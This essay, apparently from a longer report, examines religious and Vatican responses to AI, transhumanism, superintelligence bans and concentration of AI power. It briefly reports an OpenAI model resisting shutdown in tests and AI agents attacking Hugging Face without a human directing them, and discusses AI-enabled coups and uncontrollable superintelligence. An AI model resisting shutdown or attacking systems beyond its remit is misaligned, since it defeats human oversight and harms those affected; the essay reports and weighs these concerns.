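Moravec's "image and likeness" comes from Genesis. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued that popular books by writers such as Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil borrow not only religious vocabulary but also the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. The writers of those ancient texts felt alienated from a corrupt world and expected God to replace it soon with a perfect one, where the faithful would live in new and glorious bodies. In the AI version, the world's faults are that bodies die and brains are slow, machine intelligence brings about the transformation, and people enter the new world by uploading their minds. Geraci also thought that these promises brought robotics prestige and helped it attract money.

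A prediction can resemble a religious one and still be true. Isaac Newton looked for laws of nature partly because he believed in a lawgiver, and his laws still described how the planets move. Geraci's thesis does help explain why church leaders treat transhumanism as a rival as well as a bad forecast. Fernández calls it a "false mysticism" in which total trust in technology replaces faith, and waiting for the next product replaces hope. According to *Vatican theological commission warns of replacing God* (Mares, 2026), the commission warns that a "world ruled by machines" could put a "virtual God" in place of the living one.

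The resemblance is awkward for Christians too, because someone who expects the resurrection of the dead can't easily dismiss the wish to escape death as childish. Leo doesn't dismiss it, but he thinks transhumanists look for its fulfilment in the wrong place.

### Why Leo says no

One of Leo's reasons concerns people alive now. He argues that if humanity is something to surpass, some lives start to look expendable. For example, a government that believed the future belonged to machines would have some reason to send scarce electricity to a data centre rather than a dialysis ward, because it would expect the patients to contribute little to that future.

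A piano teacher can hope that her pupils will outplay her without concluding that she is worthless, and most transhumanists today insist that enhancement must be voluntary. Still, the worry that hoping for better successors devalues existing people has some historical basis. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, later served as president of Britain's Eugenics Society. The worry applies most directly to Moravec, because the view that people should bow out when they can no longer contribute implies that Herzfeld's 93-year-old friend should already have done so.

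Leo next argues that limits have value. In paragraph 118 he writes that people "do not flourish in spite of their limitations, but often through them". He says in paragraph 119 that being limited leaves room for compassion, generosity and worship. In paragraph 120 he says that anyone who wanted to suppress pain entirely would have to "extinguish love as well".

Grief is tied to love in a way that the pain of a kidney stone is not. A widow who felt nothing at her husband's death probably would not have loved him. Leo's best example is Maximilian Kolbe, whom he mentions a few paragraphs later. Kolbe was a Franciscan priest who took the place of a stranger, another prisoner condemned to starve at Auschwitz in 1941. He could make that sacrifice because he had only one life. A machine that its owners could restore from a backup the next morning could not have done so, even if it were programmed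 to be generous.

Transhumanists have an answer to this. In *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a dragon that has eaten thousands of people a day for centuries. Wise men explain that being eaten is natural and gives life its meaning. When engineers build a missile that can kill the dragon, the king grieves that they didn't start sooner. The dragon represents ageing, and Bostrom argues that people make a virtue of whatever they can't avoid. He is right that the good that comes out of suffering is rarely a reason to keep the suffering. For example, the compassion nurses learned from treating smallpox wouldn't justify bringing the disease back.

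But Bostrom's villagers still have limits after the dragon dies. They can be lonely, change their minds too late and fail their friends. Someone who lived for 300 years could still love and lose people, perhaps more of them. Leo gives good reasons to doubt that a being with no limits would be better off, but hardly any for deciding which limits to keep.

In paragraphs 122 to 126 he turns from argument to examples, starting with Beethoven's Ninth Symphony, Picasso's *Guernica* and the film *Schindler's List*. He then names the Red Cross and the Refugee Convention, followed by Martin Luther King, Nelson Mandela, Marie Curie, Dorothy Day, Benazir Bhutto and others. He ends with the "martyrs of everyday life", including parents, nurses and volunteers, and concludes that humanity, "magnificent and wounded", must never be replaced or surpassed.

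The symphony is a risky example because a machine might one day write a better one, which brings back the argument from ability. Mandela's forgiveness of the government that had imprisoned him for 27 years is a better example, and the parents are better still. A father who sits up all night with a sick child is valuable to her because he is her father, whether or not someone else could do it more skilfully.

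Most of these arguments don't apply to one version of succession. People might gradually stop having children and leave the world to machines, while everyone now living reached a comfortable old age. Nobody would have treated a living person as expendable. Human dignity gives each person who exists a claim on others, but it's hard to see how it gives one to people who are never born. A believer can reply that God told human beings to be fruitful and entrusted the earth to their care, so they may not give up that responsibility, and that God became a human being, not a machine. An atheist who regretted the end of humanity would have to regret it much as people regret the death of a language, which can be a real loss even when every speaker has lived well.

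### Going beyond the human by grace

Leo agrees with the transhumanists on one point, that a human being "is called to transcend himself" (paragraph 127). He means transcendence through grace, God's free gift of a share in the divine life. He quotes Pope Francis, who wrote that people become fully human "when we are more than human". Orthodox Christians call this process *theosis*. Using a similar word in the title of its conclusion, the theological commission describes "divinisation" as "true humanisation".

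Leo wants people to go beyond themselves, but he objects to any surpassing that leaves human beings behind. A person changed by grace is still the same person, as a pupil is after a good education, but if machines inherited the earth, it would no longer belong to human beings. Fernández's example is Francis of Assisi, a cloth merchant's son who came to embrace lepers. As far as anyone knows, Francis didn't become more intelligent, and he died in his mid-forties. Even a reader who doesn't believe in grace can see that the change was an improvement and that a larger memory wouldn't have produced it.

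### Medicine, enhancement and the line between them

Leo condemns the aim of surpassing all human limits, but not devices such as hearing aids and cochlear implants, which are meant to help people hear. Fernández says that gratitude for what new technology does in medicine "is beyond question", and objects to treating the overcoming of every limit "as the ultimate ideal". According to paragraph 118, a limitation is "not always a flaw to be corrected", which implies that some limitations are.

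This protects medicine, but it gives a hospital ethics committee very little to apply. An earlier Vatican text, *Dignitas Personae* (2008), was more definite. It accepted gene therapy on a patient's body cells in principle, if it was strictly to treat disease. It rejected genetic engineering meant to improve healthy people, partly because this would stigmatise those who lacked the favoured qualities, a concern close to Leo's worry about expendable lives.

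The line between treatment and improvement is sometimes hard to draw. A vaccine gives a healthy child protection she would not otherwise have. A drug that slowed ageing would prevent many cancers and strokes, so a doctor could prescribe it as ordinary preventive medicine, and her patients might live to 130.

Leo's reasons for rejecting succession suggest judging a treatment by whether it makes some lives seem less valuable or weakens people's attachment to one another or to God, which is a better test than whether it exceeds what is normal. A brain implant that lets a paralysed man type doesn't make anyone else's life seem less valuable, and it helps him talk to his family. A pill that abolished grief would be much more doubtful on Leo's view, even if it were perfectly safe, because it would work by weakening attachment. Parents who selected a child for intelligence would be acting on the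 ranking of lives that he fears. The drug against ageing seems acceptable, unless people took it believing they could do without one another or without God.

Uploading is the clearest case for refusing replacement. Catholics hold that body and soul form a single nature, so if a company scanned a woman's brain, ran the result on a server and let her body die, she would be dead and the company would own a program that spoke like her. If that is right, a society that uploaded itself would go extinct. Its members would have chosen the procedure believing it would make them immortal, without choosing to be replaced. A philosopher who thinks that a person is a pattern of information would say that everyone had survived. Better scanning technology would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what a person is.

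### Religious transhumanists

Some believers think that Leo separates grace from technology too sharply. They often start from the Lutheran theologian Philip Hefner, who described human beings in *The Human Factor* (1993) as God's "created co-creators", whose purpose is to bring about the future that is "most wholesome for the nature that has birthed us". The Vatican departments take a somewhat similar view in paragraph 2 of *Antiqua et nova*, which quotes the Catechism on the "collaboration of man and woman with God in perfecting the visible creation".

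Members of the Christian Transhumanist Association affirm that God's mission includes the renewal of humanity, and that Christ calls people to work against illness, hunger, injustice and death. They believe that technology, "coupled with following Christ", will help people "become more human". They can fairly point out that Christians already thank God for recoveries brought about by antibiotics, so it isn't obvious why God couldn't also work through a neural implant.

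The American theologian Stanley Hauerwas called co-creation "a remarkably bad idea" in the title of a 1983 essay on John Paul II's *Laborem Exercens*. He argued that God had finished creating and did not need people to perfect the result. Hefner's own words support a milder reply. His co-creators are themselves created, so they answer to their creator, and they must serve the good of nature, which for him includes the entire human community. A future without human beings would not serve that good. Hefner's idea therefore supports enhancement more than succession.

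Mormon transhumanists draw on a more radical theology. The Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006 and independent of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, holds that science and technology are "among the means ordained of God" by which people reach exaltation. The Church teaches that human beings can become like their heavenly Father, and many Latter-day Saints believe that he was once as they are now. If so, people could become like God through a very long progression, and machines might help them with part of it.

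Catholics don't think people can reach God by upgrading themselves. Fernández speaks of "an infinite distance" which only God can cross, so even a thousand upgrades would bring a person no closer. This disagreement is much more about God than about AI. Neither transhumanist association wants machines to push people aside. A Mormon transhumanist could agree with Leo that humanity must never be "replaced" and object only to the words "or surpassed".

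### The Vatican on existential risk

None of this would help people whom a machine displaced against their will. The Vatican departments address that danger in paragraph 101 of *Antiqua et nova*, in a discussion of weapons. They write that it is a small step from machines that kill precisely on their own to machines capable of large-scale destruction. They report that some AI researchers therefore see an "existential risk" to whole regions or to humanity itself, and they say that it "demands serious attention".

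Paragraph 102 of *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's 2025 note on AI, calls misuse by malicious people a "more immediate and pressing concern" than AI's theoretical risks. It describes AI as an extension of human power, "like any tool", and points to what people have done with power in the past. Paragraph 103 asks for a clear stand against every use of technology that inherently threatens human life.

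There is strong historical evidence that human beings commit atrocities. But the ranking depends on comparing AI to a tool, and the researchers mainly fear systems that stop behaving like one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, had no malicious user behind them.

Vatican statements have since become more direct. In July 2026 Cardinal Baldassare Reina, the Pope's vicar for the diocese of Rome, spoke in support of an appeal called the Rome Declaration. He said no machine or autonomous system belongs at the centre of decisions on humanity's survival, according to Religion Watch's *On/File*.

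### The letter to President Trump

American evangelicals addressed the danger of uncontrolled machines in an open letter to Donald Trump on 21 May 2025. Johnnie Moore, president of the Congress of Christian Leaders, and Samuel Rodriguez, president of the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference, led it. Perrigo reported in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* that Moore had served on an evangelical board for Trump's first campaign and that Rodriguez had spoken at the 2017 inauguration. Representatives of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the most extreme risks of AI, passed the letter to journalists.

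The Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025) favours rapidly developing AI for medicine and other practical uses, but opposes building autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that no one could control. It tells Trump that he leads the world "by Divine Providence". Its only specific request is for an advisory council, including people of faith, to consider both what AI can do and what it should do.

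Fox News counted 18 pastors and faith leaders among the signatories, and The Christian Post's *Evangelicals urge 'AI President' Trump to launch advisory council* counted about a dozen prominent evangelicals. The list stayed open and grew to just over thirty names. They include Doug Clay, who heads the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination, and Ted Peters, a Lutheran theologian who has used Hefner's idea of the created co-creator to defend genetic research. Peters's signature shows that someone can favour altering human biology and still oppose building machines that people can't control.

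The letter also says of the AI race, "There is no alternative. We must win," though it adds that this must not be a victory "at any cost". A country could in principle win a race to cure diseases without building anything smarter than its citizens. But Perrigo reported that Trump saw the race as one with China to reach artificial general intelligence first. If Trump read the letter with that race in mind, he could have taken it as encouragement to build the machines it warns against.

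Patheos' *AI and Public Theology* discussed the letter alongside a report that OpenAI's o3 model had resisted being shut down in tests by the research group Palisade, and asked whether an AI "self or ego" was emerging. A machine without an ego could still displace people if it kept working towards a goal that it could not achieve once switched off.

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

Five months after the letter, Moore signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a much stronger public statement about AI that would greatly outperform people. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported on it on 22 October. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence, not lifted before there is" both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public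 buy-in". An introductory note lists the signatories' concerns, from people becoming economically obsolete to human extinction. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition.

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names three religious figures among the notable signatories: Moore; Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals; and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* also drew attention to Benanti because he advises the Pope on AI. They signed as individuals, so the statement doesn't represent the Vatican's position or commit the churches in Kim's association.

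Kim said that people should use AI to help one another, "not rush to build machines and mechanisms we cannot control". Moore repeated the letter's sentence about machines that nobody knows how to control, and added that creating superintelligent ones would be "not only unacceptably dangerous and immoral, but also completely unnecessary". The next day both men signed a joint statement by Christian and Jewish leaders in Rome asking that AI remain under human control, according to Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*. *Fraternity in the age of AI*, an appeal by a roundtable of experts from several faiths, objects to the "vast and rapidly growing sums" that companies spend on systems that might surpass human intelligence.

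The October statement sets two conditions for lifting its prohibition on superintelligence. If scientists really could show that people would remain able to control a superintelligence, it could not displace them against their will. Requiring public support would prevent a few engineers from choosing a successor on everyone's behalf. But once both conditions were met, nothing in the statement would stop a willing public from handing the world over. Leo would still object, because he doesn't think a popular vote can make replacing humanity acceptable. Moore signed the statement, but his word "immoral" suggests that he might object too.

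## AI as a means for some people to rule others

If scientists learned to build a superintelligence that people could control, a few people would probably control it and everyone else would live with their decisions. A machine can be fully subordinate even when only its owners choose its purposes and command it. Religious leaders who want AI to obey people therefore have to specify which people it should obey.

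### C. S. Lewis on power over nature

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis, an Oxford literary scholar and Anglican writer, argued that humanity's power over nature is really "a power exercised by some men over other men with Nature as its instrument". He thought this was true of every increase in that power, and gave three examples: the aeroplane, the wireless and the contraceptive. Many people could pay to use them, but whoever made, sold or licensed them could refuse. Aeroplanes could also be used to bomb those same people, and the wireless to direct propaganda at them. Contraceptives, he said, gave the living power over people not yet born.

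Lewis meant his claim to hold even if the people with the power were good. As a general rule, it is too strong. The printing press, for example, helped Luther defy a pope and an emperor. Whether an invention concentrates power depends a lot on who can afford to own and run it, and very few organisations can afford to train a leading AI model.

AI could also remove a limit on rulers that Lewis's three inventions left in place, which is their need for soldiers, police and clerks who can refuse orders. In Exodus 1, Pharaoh orders two midwives to kill newborn Hebrew boys, but they let the boys live. An obedient machine would have carried out the order. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made a secular version of this point in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), arguing that AI systems loyal to one leader could do the work of the people whose cooperation a coup now requires.

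One remedy is to build AI that refuses some orders. Such an AI can still meet the demand that people be able to correct it, because refusing to act is different from resisting being switched off. A police robot could refuse to fire on a peaceful crowd and still let its owners shut it down. The owners could then retrain it to fire, so its refusal protects the crowd only if someone else can find out about the retraining and stop it.

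### The technocratic paradigm and private power

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV describes two ways in which technology can come to rule people. One of them, the technocratic paradigm, involves no ruler. In paragraph 92 he says that technology can become "the standard by which everything is judged", so that it determines what matters and what people may discard. For example, the manager of a care home might buy software that counts the minutes each carer spends on a task. After a year, the software may have influenced her as much as her staff, and she may think of a chat with a resident as wasted time, although nobody decided that chatting was worthless.

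Leo says in paragraph 93 that the inventions can do great good, but he quotes the theologian Romano Guardini's remark that modern people have "not been trained to use power well". In paragraph 94 he repeats Paul VI's warning that technical and economic growth without moral progress will eventually turn against humanity.

In paragraphs 5 and 95, Leo says that states used to guide innovation, but private companies are now its main drivers. These companies often work across borders and have more resources than many governments. They control the platforms, data and computing power, so they decide who gets access and what people see. Leo thinks that when a few hold such power, it tends to become opaque and escape public oversight.

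Leo calls the private character of this power unprecedented, which is an exaggeration. By the early nineteenth century, the East India Company governed much of India with an army of about 200,000 men. Leo also emphasizes companies, whereas Lewis expected the danger to come from an all-powerful state equipped with scientific methods. Governments can still buy AI, ban it or order companies to hand it over.

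A dispute in 2026 shows why it isn't enough to ask whether power is public or private. According to InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology news site, Anthropic said it would restrict the use of its technology for autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans, and fell out publicly with the Pentagon. Leo would presumably welcome those limits, but a company's managers set them and voters had no say.

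Protestants have often argued more bluntly that power should be limited because everyone is a sinner. The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr wrote in 1944 that people's capacity for justice makes democracy possible and their inclination to injustice makes it necessary. On this view, the people running an AI company should be subject to checks even if they have good character. In paragraph 96, Leo judges digital power by whether it encourages participation, protects vulnerable people and gives everyone fair access.

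### A slower pace of what?

In paragraph 106 Leo calls for prudence, rigorous evaluation and "even, at times, a slower pace in adopting AI", because he thinks the technology moves faster than the laws, institutions and public understanding that are supposed to govern it. He denies that such caution means opposing progress. He says appeals to ethics aren't enough without robust laws, independent oversight, informed users and politicians who do their job.

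His request covers only "adopting" AI. A school can wait two years before giving pupils an AI tutor while the company that makes it keeps training more powerful models as fast as it can. Slower adoption protects people from a badly tested product, but it protects them much less from a model that nobody can control, because such a model could emerge inside the company before anyone has bought it.

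In paragraph 107 Leo goes further and asks for politics "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating", so that communities still have time to take part and ask questions. That could include slowing development as well, though he doesn't say so. His reason differs from that of a researcher who wants time to make AI safe, because he would want people to have the chance to discuss even a perfectly safe system before it changed their lives.

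### Why alignment is not enough

Leo objects to alignment in the same paragraph, writing that a more moral AI "is not enough if that morality is determined by a few". He doesn't reject the attempt to give machines human values, but says people must also be able to discuss those values openly and judge them by shared standards of social justice. Otherwise, the companies' moral vision will become the "invisible infrastructure" of their systems.

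Suppose a chatbot advises 200 million people, and its makers have trained it to value personal independence above duty to family. A woman asks it whether to move home to look after her father. The advice she gets is kind and sensible but slightly biased toward independence, and millions of others get advice with the same bias. A newspaper columnist with the same opinion would have less influence, and her readers would know the opinion was hers.

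Lewis had a similar worry about an imagined generation of "Conditioners" who could decide what kind of conscience other people would have. He said earlier teachers had passed on a morality they believed also bound them, which he found in Jewish, Hindu, Chinese, Greek and other sources. The Conditioners would not be bound by that morality and would choose as they liked. By Lewis's standard, a small company might legitimately teach a model ordinary honesty, because its staff also owe people honesty, but Leo would still want other people to have a say.

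Secular researchers have reached a similar position. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind argued that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, rather than to identify the true morality. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them, then trained a model on the result. The public's rules and the company's overlapped by roughly half. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disabled people, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. The exercise is a real but limited example of what Leo wants, because the company chose the participants' country, turned their votes into training rules and decided what to keep.

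This objection is awkward for a pope to make, because Catholics don't believe that moral truth depends on a vote. Leo would not accept an AI that encouraged assisted suicide, even if most users approved of it. He could answer that the Church teaches in public, under its own name, and that people can argue with it or leave. It is much harder to escape an unannounced moral view built into the software of a bank, a school and a hospital.

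In paragraph 111 he asks developers to embed values in their work transparently and with responsibility towards the communities it affects. Developers can't avoid making some choices. If they make them openly and let others change them, this request is consistent with what he has just said, that a few people shouldn't have this task.

### What "disarming" AI means

Leo uses "disarm" in paragraph 110 to cover several demands. He wants companies and countries to stop competing for dominance through more powerful algorithms and larger datasets, and he wants people to reject the idea that technical power "automatically confers the right to govern". He also wants AI to be free from monopolies, open to debate and suited to many cultures. He says regulation alone would not be enough.

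His rejection of a technical right to govern is the clearest of these. It counters Levandowski's argument that the smarter party should be in charge, and it applies equally to smart machines and their owners. For example, being able to build a system that runs a city's transport does not give an engineer the right to decide where the buses go.

The other demands can conflict. Breaking up a monopoly creates more competitors, who may race harder and would find it more difficult to agree to slow down. Publishing a model so that anyone can run it takes control away from its maker, but makes the model nearly impossible to recall if it proves dangerous. Leo doesn't say which demand should take priority, so governments that favour open models and governments that favour strict control could both claim to be disarming AI.

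### A town buys a triage system

Leo's most practical proposal is to apply subsidiarity to technology. Pius XI gave the principle its classic form in 1931, when he called it an injustice for a larger body to take over what smaller ones can do for themselves. Pius was thinking mostly of the state, but Leo says in paragraph 71 that in digital matters the highest level is now the large technology companies, and that they shouldn't impose their systems "in an opaque and unilateral manner". He asks for independent checks, transparent algorithms, fair access to data and ways to appeal.

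Imagine a town of 30,000 people with one hospital. The group that owns the hospital buys a system to sort emergency patients by urgency, which its maker trained in large cities to predict who will need a bed within a day. A farm worker who has learned not to complain says his chest pain is probably indigestion, and the system puts him near the back of the queue. Nurses can overrule the system, but they can't change how it works, and the maker updates it overnight.

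Under subsidiarity, the hospital would ask its nurses, ambulance crews and patients what should count as urgent before it signed the contract. The definition of urgency can matter more than the quality of the software. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a program that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. It used each patient's predicted cost as a measure of how ill they were. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the program ranked them below white patients who were no sicker. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from about 18% to 47%.

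The hospital would also test the system on its own past cases and publish the results. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) did this at the University of Michigan with a program that hundreds of American hospitals used to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They found that the program missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all the patients in the hospital.

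A patient having a heart attack can't wait three weeks for an appeal, so any patient should be able to ask a nurse to reassess him within a few minutes. The hospital should record how often the nurse disagrees with the machine. Staff should also be able to undo a bad update without the maker's permission. Leo writes in paragraph 109 that communities must be able to make "choices and corrections", not merely oversee standards that others have set.

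The town could not do all of this alone. Nobody there can examine a large model for hidden faults, so a national regulator should do that. Leo says in paragraph 69 that subsidiarity does not excuse the state from acting. National law also has to protect people from the town. If residents voted to put themselves ahead of migrant workers from the surrounding farms, the decision would be local and participatory, but it would still violate the equal dignity that Leo's whole argument depends on.

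If the system would save one life a month, six months of consultation meetings would lead to about six preventable deaths. The hospital could reduce that number by running the system silently beside the nurses from the first week, so that staff could compare its rankings with their own before anyone relied on it.

### An AI founder beside the pope

National Catholic Reporter (2026) described Anthropic's Chris Olah as a 33-year-old atheist and billionaire sitting in a row of cardinals and theologians at the encyclical's launch in the Vatican's synod hall. The political theologian Anna Rowlands spoke before him and placed the encyclical in the tradition of Catholic social doctrine, according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed*.

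Olah (2026) began *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* with an argument about his own industry that largely resembles Niebuhr's. He said that every leading AI company, including Anthropic, works under pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing. Each has to make money, stay at the front of research and respond to geopolitics, and its staff are subject to pride and ambition. Good intentions don't remove these pressures, he said, so the world needs critics who are not subject to them.

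Olah then asked for the Church's help with three questions. The first was how to share the gains from AI with the global poor if it displaces human labour on a very large scale while a few rich countries develop it. He said no mechanism for this exists. The second was what a good life would look like for families surrounded by AI, and the third was what AI models are.

He also said that leaders of many faiths shared a conviction that "if this technology is coming, it must go well". He assumed in the speech that it was coming. Leo complains in paragraph 106 that people present technological change as "necessary and inevitable", so the two men may have disagreed about more than their friendly joint appearance suggested.

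A Vatican official conceded that inviting an Anthropic co-founder to speak was unusual but called it a sign of how seriously Leo wants to engage with the world, according to National Catholic Reporter's *Pope Leo, Anthropic co-founder call for church-tech ethics partnership*. But Leo warns in paragraph 108 about small, highly influential groups, and Anthropic belongs to one. Appearing beside the pope gave the company publicity it could not have bought. If someone from the industry was to speak, one of the hidden and often exploited workers whom Leo mentions in paragraph 109 had at least as good a claim.

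In Olah's defence, he admitted something unflattering about his company in front of the people best placed to repeat it, and Leo did not soften the text for his guest. Still, Anthropic gave up little by it. Leo asks for independent oversight and law, which a company can't simply ignore, whereas it can listen to the critics Olah asked for, "who will tell the labs when we are failing", and carry on.

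### Objections from the market and from AI researchers

A Catholic who favours free markets could object that competition already does much of what Leo wants. OpenAI looked dominant when it released ChatGPT in 2022, but within a few years it had many rivals, some of which let anyone download their models. Strict rules tend to favour large companies that can afford lawyers, and an agreement between the leading companies to slow down would look much like a cartel, especially to a newcomer. John Paul II wrote in *Centesimus Annus* (1991) that the free market seems to be the most efficient way to use resources and respond to needs.

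John Paul added that many human needs have no place in the market. This suggests the best reply, which is that competition gives power to customers, and the people whom AI affects often aren't the customers. The hospital buys the triage system, and the farm worker has never heard of the company that made it and can't look for another hospital while he is having a heart attack.

The information architect Jorge Arango says in a post that the encyclical isn't an argument against technology, private property or free markets. That is broadly right, though people who believe strongly in property rights will find plenty to dislike. In paragraph 108, for example, Leo says that ownership of data can't be left solely in private hands, and suggests managing data as a shared good.

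Engineers may object that Leo gives them nothing they can implement. People around the world disagree about abortion, blasphemy and how much children owe their parents, so there may be no "shared standards of social justice" for a chatbot to follow. Leo could reply that a country can require companies to publish their rules and hear objections without first agreeing on everything. Many disputes would remain open, but users would know what the company had decided.

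AI safety researchers have a more serious objection. Many of them think nobody yet knows how to reliably give a very capable system any set of values. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, weren't carrying out the moral vision of OpenAI's managers. Leo writes as if companies could give a machine whatever morality they chose, and the main problem were that too few people did the choosing. But if alignment fails, a committee chosen by all of humanity would be no more able to give a machine its values than one billionaire would.

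This objection shows that paragraph 107 is incomplete, but not that it is wrong. Leo calls open discussion "a further condition", so he is asking for it in addition to alignment. The two problems also affect each other. A company that alone decides what its model should value will probably also decide whether the training has worked, and it has commercial reasons to conclude that it has.

### What the joint declarations commit anyone to

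Several groups of religious leaders have joined companies or scientists in asking that AI serve everyone. The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) is the oldest of these texts and has the most powerful signatories. The first were the Academy (a Vatican body), Microsoft, IBM, the United Nations' food agency and Italy's innovation minister. They "committed to request the development" of AI that serves every person and does not have profit or the gradual replacement of workers as its only goal. Microsoft could have committed to developing such AI itself.

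*The call*, on the Rome Call campaign's own website, puts the commitment more strongly, saying that signatories agree to follow six principles: transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. The first principle requires AI systems to be understandable to all, yet, as Leo admits, nobody fully understands them. By that standard, a signatory that sells a large language model is already in breach, but the Call provides for no inspector, deadline or penalty.

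On 10 July 2024 leaders from Buddhist, Hindu, Zoroastrian, Bahá'í and other communities signed the Call in Hiroshima's Peace Memorial Park, alongside Christians, Jews and Muslims. The Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) counted eleven religions and sixteen new signatories. It argued that the Call represents most people on the planet, because 85% of them identify with a religion and leaders of all the major religions have signed. That doesn't follow, since the signatories couldn't sign for all their fellow believers, most of whom have probably never heard of the Call. The organisers also issued a separate Hiroshima Appeal calling for an immediate end to all armed conflicts. Another text from the event described the governance of generative AI as a continuing process that needs "a sustained commitment from all stakeholders".

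The human fraternity appeal of September 2025 makes tougher demands. According to LeggeZero's *Our Appeal for the Future of AI (and Humans)* (2025), its drafters met several times online, then gathered in the offices of St Peter's Basilica to write it. *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility*, by Benanti, Bengio and colleagues, also lists as drafters Geoffrey Hinton, who with Yoshua Bengio did much of the research behind modern AI, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

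*Fraternity in the age of AI* says that AI must be "a tool, not an authority", and that nobody should monopolise its benefits. It calls for a binding treaty and an independent institution with power to enforce it. It also calls for a right to live free of AI, which would be hard to guarantee to someone whose bank, employer and doctor all use it. Its conditions for permitting superintelligence are almost the same as those in the public statement that followed in October. It addresses Pope Leo, world leaders and "all People of Good Will", but includes no commitments by its drafters.

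Faith leaders at a 2026 summit in Athens reaffirmed the joint statement that Christian and Jewish leaders had signed in Rome the previous October. The National Association of Evangelicals lists the statement's five principles as accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity and the common good. A company could meet the first four even if one person owned it and decided everything its AI did.

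The Faith-AI Covenant is still in preparation, so it doesn't commit anyone to anything yet. The Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, based in Geneva, runs it with Precognition, a company led by the former British minister Joanna Shields. The Alliance held the first meeting behind closed doors in New York on 30 April (Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic took part, along with Sikh, Jewish, Muslim, Hindu, Buddhist, Bahá'í and Christian groups. In June, Anthropic led a session on advanced AI in Paris, according to the Alliance's *Faith-AI Covenant Paris Roundtable Explores Human Dignity, Trust and Resilience* (2026).

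Participants at a meeting in Nairobi in October discussed, among other things, AI tools that translate extremist recruitment material into Swahili and Somali. A fourth meeting was due in Singapore on 4 December, according to Al Bayan's *سنغافورة تستضيف غداً الاجتماع الرابع لمبادرة "ميثاق بوصلة الإيمان والذكاء الاصطناعي"* (2026). The final meeting will be in Abu Dhabi in 2027, according to WAM's *Faith-AI Covenant Nairobi Roundtable addresses human dignity, youth resilience, African voices* (2026).

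Shields hopes for a set of principles that companies will adopt. Diana Gerson of the New York Board of Rabbis, who attended the first meeting, pointed out that religious communities rank their priorities differently, InfoCom reported. The project takes the United Arab Emirates as its model because the country combines heavy investment in AI with support for interfaith dialogue. The Emirates are hereditary monarchies, so this model doesn't show how ordinary people could have a say over those who control AI.

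The Rome Declaration is the most specific of these texts about what companies should stop doing. More than 200 people attended the assembly that produced it, and it was signed on Rome's Capitoline Hill on 16 July 2026, according to CADE's *Nobel laureates sign Rome Declaration on nuclear weapons and AI* (2026). The signatories included two Nobel Peace Prize winners, former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos and Congolese doctor Denis Mukwege, according to The Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026).

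The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) calls for a "coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development", supported by verification and by evaluations inside and outside AI companies. Its signatories say that no organisation should start fully automated self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people, unless someone can monitor the process and stop it. They want developers to publish the principles that guide their models and to be liable if the models don't follow them. The declaration also covers nuclear disarmament and keeping nuclear launch decisions with people.

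A press release said that Leo's encyclical had inspired the declaration, according to Catholic World Report's *Echoing Pope Leo XIV, experts sign Rome declaration on limits for AI*. Leo asks for slower adoption of AI, and the signatories go further by asking for slower development. They ask for less than he does on how values are chosen. A company could meet their demands by publishing its principles and following them fully, even if only a few people had written them.

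### What has changed since

Religious influence on company practice is clearest in Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants its chatbot to have. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that religious and ethics leaders helped with it. This involved people from outside the company, as Leo wants, but Anthropic chose whom to ask and kept the final decision.

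Any effect on law is harder to trace. The Rome Call asks that people get information on the logic behind automated decisions, and European law now requires something similar. But the European Union's data protection law already included such a right when it took effect in 2018, two years before the Call, so the Vatican may have been following existing law.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman agreed with him. The signatories in Rome had asked for similar measures two months earlier, but they may have had little influence on the companies, since the attack on Hugging Face had given the companies their own reasons to act. In November the American bishops' new task force asked for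 regulation and protection for workers. Regulation could slow AI development, but it could also improve documentation without slowing development.

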